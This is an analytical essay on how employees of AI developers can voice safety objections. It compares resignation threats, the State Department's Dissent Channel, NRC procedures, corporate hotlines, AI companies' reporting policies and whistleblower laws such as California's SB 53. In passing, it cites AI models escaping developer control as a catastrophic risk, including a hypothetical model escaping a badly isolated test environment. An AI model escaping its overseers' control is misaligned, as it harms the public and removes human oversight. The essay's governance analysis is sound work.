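| July 2026 letter | 1,324 signed by 2 August | Executives and staff agreed on cautious wording | Nobody threatened to leave | Government help to develop tools for pacing AI | Companies endorsed it; some political support |

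The number of staff who make a demand matters less than what the employer would lose by refusing it. The Maven petitioners and the July signatories were both a small minority of staff, but the Maven petitioners objected to a specific contract that their own employer could end. The demand at OpenAI was just as specific, and refusing it might have destroyed the company.

A threat to leave gives an employer a reason to compromise that a completed resignation does not. Suppose meeting a team's demand would cost a company $50 million and losing the team would cost $200 million. If refusing would raise the chance of losing the team by 40 percentage points, the expected cost of refusing is $80 million, so the company does better to agree. Once the team has left, the company has lost the $200 million whatever it does. Meeting the demand would then cost another $50 million and bring no benefit, unless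 the leavers would return or others were about to follow them.

Staff have bargaining power only if their decision to leave depends on what the company does. But threats to leave stop working if nobody ever carries one out. The dozen resignations at Google probably made the petition more persuasive by showing that some staff were serious. If one resignation makes others more likely, it also shows managers that they could lose more people.

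Safety staff on their own are in a weak position to make such threats. Kokotajlo's 30 colleagues would have been about 4% of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, and the company could have kept selling ChatGPT without them. Safety staff's work may be very hard to replace from the public's point of view but bring in little revenue. The threat of losing them will worry a company that values safety, but it may have little effect on a careless one, where they most need leverage.

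Their threats to resign are also harder to believe. If Marks stays because he thinks his research reduces the risk of extinction, then by his own reasoning leaving could increase that risk, and managers know this. He could still make a credible threat if he thought that a particular decision would make his work useless, or that he could do that work equally well at another company. Safety staff who disagree about when leaving is justified will find it difficult to make a joint threat.

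Safety staff would have more power if a company could not legally release a model without their approval, though managers might still find someone willing to approve it. It would also help if the people who build the models joined them. The July letter may have made that easier. Schulman wrote that he signed because it helped to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people know others share their concern. Employees are more likely to risk a joint threat if they expect colleagues to stand by it. However, none of the 1,324 signatories promised to stand by one. Their leverage also may not last, because a company has less to fear from losing researchers if AI can do more of the research. Anthropic already produces 80% of its code with its own AI tool, according to Willison.

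## Do formal dissent channels work?

Staff can rarely organise a credible joint threat to leave, so most people who object to a decision can only argue with their managers. A dissent channel lets them send their objections directly to the decision-makers. If such channels worked well, fewer people might have to resign to be heard. The US State Department has run one since the early 1970s, and its record is the best place to look for evidence.

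### How the State Department's channel works

Under the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its staff manual, an objection goes through four steps:

1. An employee writes a message and labels it as dissent. Any American citizen on the staff may do this, but contractors, retired staff and foreign employees may not.
2. She can show the message to her supervisor but needs nobody's approval. An ambassador who receives it must send it to Washington promptly, even if he disagrees with it.
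3. The Policy Planning Staff, who advise the secretary of state, pass copies to the secretary and four other officials. They acknowledge the message within two working days.
4. They send a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days.

Managers may not mention the dissent in a performance review or hold the opinions in it against the employee. Anyone who retaliates, or who reveals the message to unauthorised people, faces discipline. The department's inspector general investigates complaints.

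The channel accepts only objections to foreign policy, and an employee who suspects fraud or lawbreaking goes to the inspector general instead. Most whistleblowing procedures concern illegal conduct, so this channel is a closer match for the disputes at AI developers, where many of the people who resigned objected to decisions that were legal.

The rules entitle the employee to a reply, but not to an independent judgement. The officials who write the reply work for the secretary whose policy the employee is criticising. The chair of the Open Forum, a staff group that promotes alternative ideas, clears each reply but checks only that it follows the rules.

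### How the channel began

In 1970, about 250 State Department employees signed a statement opposing American military action in Cambodia. Richard Nixon wanted to fire them, but the department resisted. The former diplomat Harry Kopp writes in *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* that the department then created its Dissent Channel partly to keep dissent out of the press.

State Department staff gained a formal right to dissent in February 1971, according to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. Under the first instructions, issued that November, staff were to keep their objections in-house, at least initially, and no one was obliged to act on them. The Open Forum protested. In April 1972 the department officially established the channel and made one office responsible for handling its messages.

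In April 1971, staff at the American consulate in Dhaka had already used the new right to dissent, sending a message that urged the Nixon administration to oppose the Pakistani army's killing of civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon, who was using Pakistan as a go-between in his secret approach to China, did not change course. The State Department recalled the consul general, Archer Blood, who had endorsed the message, and his career never fully recovered.

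Few people have used the channel since. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files, an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017) puts the department's American staff at about 25,000, which works out to roughly one message a year for every 2,800 employees.

A low number of dissent messages is hard to interpret because it could reflect either fear or success. Foreign Service staff sent a record 33 messages in 1977 but only five in 1983. Many officers said in 1984 that they were afraid to use the channel, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service's personnel system, suggested that the decline might be a sign of success.

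### What the cables changed

Kopp writes that only a handful of messages have affected policy. Berndt and Holzer are more positive, saying that dissents have prompted policy reviews, shifted timetables and influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. But Holzer used to oversee the channel, and the recent examples are classified, so outsiders can't check whether a message changed a policy or the policy would have changed anyway.

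The Congressional Research Service looked at the few dissent messages that had become public and found one apparent success, a leaked 1992 cable on Bosnia that some people credit with leading to the 1995 peace agreement. That gives the cable too much credit, because the Srebrenica massacre and a NATO bombing campaign came in between.

In June 2016, 51 officials signed a memo calling for military strikes on the Syrian government to make it respect a ceasefire. The secretary of state, John Kerry, met about ten of them for half an hour and reportedly called the memo "very good" (DW, *Kerry meets diplomats who dissented with Obama on Syria*, 2016). Officials told Reuters they did not expect Barack Obama to change his policy (*Kerry meets authors of dissenting cable on U.S. Syria policy*, 2016), and he did not. Donald Trump bombed a Syrian air base the following April, but he was responding to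 a chemical attack.

About 1,000 State Department employees signed a message in January 2017 against Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. It passed from person to person online, and the *New York Times* published a version. Trump's spokesman said the signatories should "either get with the program, or they can go". The administration rewrote the ban within weeks, but only after federal courts had blocked it.

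Kopp thinks mass signatures defeat the purpose of the channel. A memo that 1,000 people have seen is almost certain to leak, and it becomes a political statement to the public instead of advice to the secretary. That is a real drawback, but a confidential memo from one diplomat is much easier to ignore.

The cable from Kabul is the hardest case to judge. On 13 July 2021, about two dozen diplomats at the embassy there warned of a possible Taliban takeover and urged the department to begin an airlift, a source told NBC Bay Area (2021). They used the channel because they felt officials had ignored their earlier warnings as alarmist, according to Atwood's *US diplomats sent cable warning of potential catastrophe in Afghanistan last month*.

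Secretary of State Antony Blinken later told senators, "I read it. I responded to it." He added that the cable had not predicted a collapse before American forces left, according to *Cable From US Embassy in Kabul Did Not Warn of Govt. Collapse* (2021), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. The day after the diplomats sent the cable, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States. The government must already have been planning the flights, because one day is too short to organise them. Kabul fell on 15 August, and most of the evacuation took place in the chaos that followed.

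Blinken eventually let two members of Congress read the cable, a step that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response* calls unprecedented. But the chairman could not discuss the classified contents. Although the diplomats apparently saw the danger clearly and got their warning to the right person, the public still can't compare the warning with the reply.

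### The channel in 2026

The State Department's internal dissent channel still formally exists. The department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised on 2 September, requires employees to submit public comments on foreign policy for advance review but exempts messages sent through the channel.

Staff may not feel free to use the dissent channel. The diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), received 1,061 responses to a survey in August and September 2026. In AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some respondents said that reports from the field had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The union is in open conflict with the administration, and its unhappiest members may have been the most likely to respond. Still, a diplomat afraid to report bad news in an ordinary cable will probably not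 send the secretary a formal dissent.

Recent dissent has not fared better than earlier attempts. Hundreds of diplomats used the channel in 2025 to protest the dismantling of the foreign aid agency USAID, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling*. Their message prompted congressional inquiries, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), which the union publishes, but the administration still closed the agency.

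### A channel that has to reach a decision

Other American agencies also have dissent channels. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public successes. Many employees considered the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, though some users said they had suffered none. The review also distinguished channels that only report a disagreement to senior officials from those that try to resolve it.

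Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power stations, can file a "differing professional opinion" if they think the agency has made a technical mistake. A panel, normally of three people, examines the opinion and writes a report. The employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then makes a decision, which the employee can appeal. The employee can also ask the agency to publish the file.

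Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant was violating its licence because nearby faults might shake it harder than its approved safety analysis allowed. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. The NRC then published the file, so outside engineers can read Peck's argument and the panel's answer and decide who was right, which nobody can do with the Kabul cable.

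Peck's case does not show that the process is fair, because the manager who decides works for the agency whose judgement is in question. The NRC's own 2018 study of reprisal reported that some employees who had raised differing views believed managers had punished them for it.

The NRC's approach suits questions with a technical answer, such as how much shaking a pipe can survive. A panel could examine a claim that an AI developer had tested a model badly, but it could not settle whether the company should work for the Pentagon or race its competitors, because those disputes are largely about values and forecasts.

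### What company hotlines show

Most large companies have a hotline or website where employees can report misconduct, often anonymously. Researchers have much better data on these systems than on government channels. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies listed in the United States. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and government fines, and the sums involved were smaller.

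In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch summarise an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation.

| Outcome at companies with more active systems | Next year | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
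| Total settlement payments | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

They also found no sign that companies with more internal reports had more whistleblowers going to regulators.

More complaints can be a good sign, because the number of reports depends on how often staff speak up as well as how often things go wrong. Suppose one company has 100 incidents of misconduct in a year and its staff report 10% of them, while a second has 50 incidents and its staff report 60%. The second company receives 30 reports and the first only 10, although the second has half as much misconduct. Managers at the second company never hear about 20 incidents, compared with 90 at the first.

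In a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, a firm that sells reporting systems, Stubben and Welch write that compliance officers told them many leadership teams aimed for zero reports. But a company can receive zero reports because it hasn't told its staff that the hotline exists.

Companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, which Stubben and Welch reasonably take as evidence that managers use the information. If serious misconduct drove both reports and lawsuits, those companies should have had more lawsuits. But the figures do not prove that hotlines prevent trouble, because good management could both make staff comfortable about reporting and keep the company out of court. Companies with weaker governance did use their reporting systems less, as that explanation predicts.

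A company may also have a hotline that doesn't work. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of about 250 companies with enquiries about possible misconduct. He met an obstacle at roughly a fifth of them, such as a disconnected telephone number or an email address that rejected his message. He tested whether someone could get through and receive a response, not whether the company would fix a problem.

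Whether a dissent channel works also depends on what happens after a report. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper considers usual in practice. It also warns that a reporting system can make a company look compliant when misconduct is common. Participants in a laboratory have no careers at stake, so the experiment is better evidence that such systems can backfire than of how often they do.

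These studies mostly concern theft, harassment and falsified accounts, which managers usually agree are wrong once they know about them. A safety researcher may instead be objecting to something her chief executive knowingly chose, and more information may not change his mind.

### What AI developers offer their staff

In an open letter in June 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for an anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with their company's board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. The companies' published policies offer only part of this.

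OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and a published policy on raising concerns. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, OpenAI has since April 2025 invited any employee to report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company is applying it. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

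Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it. Reports about that executive would go to the board. It also promised to protect staff who made reports from retaliation.

In its code of conduct, Google tells employees to speak up if they see something that isn't right, and it forbids retaliation. This is a general rule that covers everything from bribery to harassment, not a procedure for disputes about AI risk.

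Anthropic's reporting route deals with breaches of its policy, such as skipping a required test. It would not obviously suit Coxon, who thought Anthropic should not be in the race at all. OpenAI's wording is a little broader because it includes concerns about how the company applies its framework, but it may not cover the concern that the framework itself is too weak. The State Department's rules require a reasoned reply by a set date, but neither company's document does.

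If Google had been required to reply to Turner, it might still have rejected the limits on government contracts that he drafted there, but someone senior would have had to explain why in writing.

Outside assessments suggest that the companies are also weak at governing risk in general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria include whether a company encourages its staff to speak up. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

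Governance was also the area where companies fell furthest behind their competitors' best practices. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 75%, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most did not describe a senior executive in charge of risk oversight. In such companies, it may be unclear who has the authority to act on a warning from staff.

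These scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice. A developer whose document has little detail might still listen well to its staff. No AI developer appears to have published how many safety objections its staff raise, how quickly it answers them or how often it changes a decision as a result, so outsiders know less about these channels than about the State Department's.

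### What the law protects

Laws that protect whistleblowers usually cover reports of illegal conduct, but few laws limit how dangerous an AI model a company may build. An employee who correctly warns that a product might kill thousands of people may therefore have no legal protection, because there is no violation to report.

California has partly closed this gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended clear protection for whistleblowers. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing an employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not need to show that anyone broke the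 law. Under the law, catastrophic risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The law also covers reports that a company has violated SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a promise that sounds voluntary can now be illegal. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine can reach $1 million per violation, but that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

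SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give anyone who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response, and must pass reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter. These requirements are stronger than the duties the companies had set themselves, though a monthly update could contain little of substance.

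The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not cover posting on X or talking to an independent evaluator such as METR. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with METR.

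Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if their earlier reports brought no proper response or the danger to the public is imminent. A breach can be an act that defeats the purpose of the rules without strictly violating them, so the directive may cover some lawful conduct. A separate code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, commits developers not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models. But the code is voluntary, and European law does little to protect a researcher employed in San Francisco.

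British law protects Google DeepMind's London staff when they report a concern that they reasonably believe shows a danger to someone's health or safety, if they also reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. They do not have to allege a crime. The conditions for going to the press are stricter than those for telling an employer or a regulator.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more American employees than SB 53 does. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect staff who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, whether or not the company broke a law. Congress had apparently not passed it by early December 2026.

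| Rule | In force? | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? | Whom can staff tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Certain colleagues, state attorney general, federal authorities |
| EU whistleblower directive | For the AI Act, since August 2026 | Partly | Employer, regulators, sometimes the public |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, for serious risks from models | Regulators |
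| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | Yes | Employer, regulators, Congress |

### Can a channel replace a resignation?

A good channel can probably prevent some resignations, especially those over a mistake that managers would want to correct. It is much less likely to prevent resignations over a policy that leaders chose deliberately. The State Department's channel has existed for more than 50 years, and diplomats still resign over policy. Three left in 2003 over the invasion of Iraq, and according to the Congressional Research Service, all three also sent dissent messages. The department tells recruits that they can dissent internally and may consider resigning if they still can't defend a policy in public.

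Some people also want an audience that a confidential channel can't provide. A former diplomat wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2013) that resigning had been the most effective way to publicise dissent within the department and around the world. Others want no part in work they object to, and even a prompt and thoughtful reply doesn't resolve their objection if the work continues.

A channel can even help an employer contain its critics. Kopp quotes the historian Hannah Gurman, who argues that the State Department's channel let it formally encourage dissent while "deflating the most serious threat", which was that staff would publicly reject the policy. The delay of 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, may matter more at an AI developer than in diplomacy, because a company can finish training a model and release it while an employee waits for an answer.

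The stronger case for formal dissent channels is that they make later resignations more informative. An employee who resigns and writes that managers neglected safety is giving an opinion about the company's culture. But if she can show that she warned in March that a test environment was badly isolated, that a named executive rejected the warning in April, and that a model escaped from the environment in July, outsiders can check what the company knew and when.

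A confidentiality agreement may stop a departing employee from publishing a warning she raised internally. She might still be able to say when she raised it and whether anyone replied, and a regulator or outside evaluator with access to the file could confirm both. When a company's auditor resigns, the auditor and the company already leave a similar record, with an account from each side.

A single ignored warning can mislead outsiders about how a company handles dissent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound company fails to answer 10% of its staff's safety objections and a poor one fails to answer 60%. An outsider who picked one objection at random would be six times as likely to find it unanswered at the poor company. But people whose objections the company ignored are the most likely to resign and say so. If staff at each company file 30 objections a year, the chance that at least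 one goes unanswered is 96% at the sound company and almost 100% at the poor one, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about the company as a whole from a single example.

The totals would be far more useful to them. The sound company would leave about three of its 30 objections unanswered, and the poor one about 18. An AI developer could publish those numbers each year without revealing any secrets, and let an outside evaluator check them against the files. The evaluator would also need to ask staff whether they felt safe using the channel, because a company where everyone was too afraid to object would have no unanswered objections.
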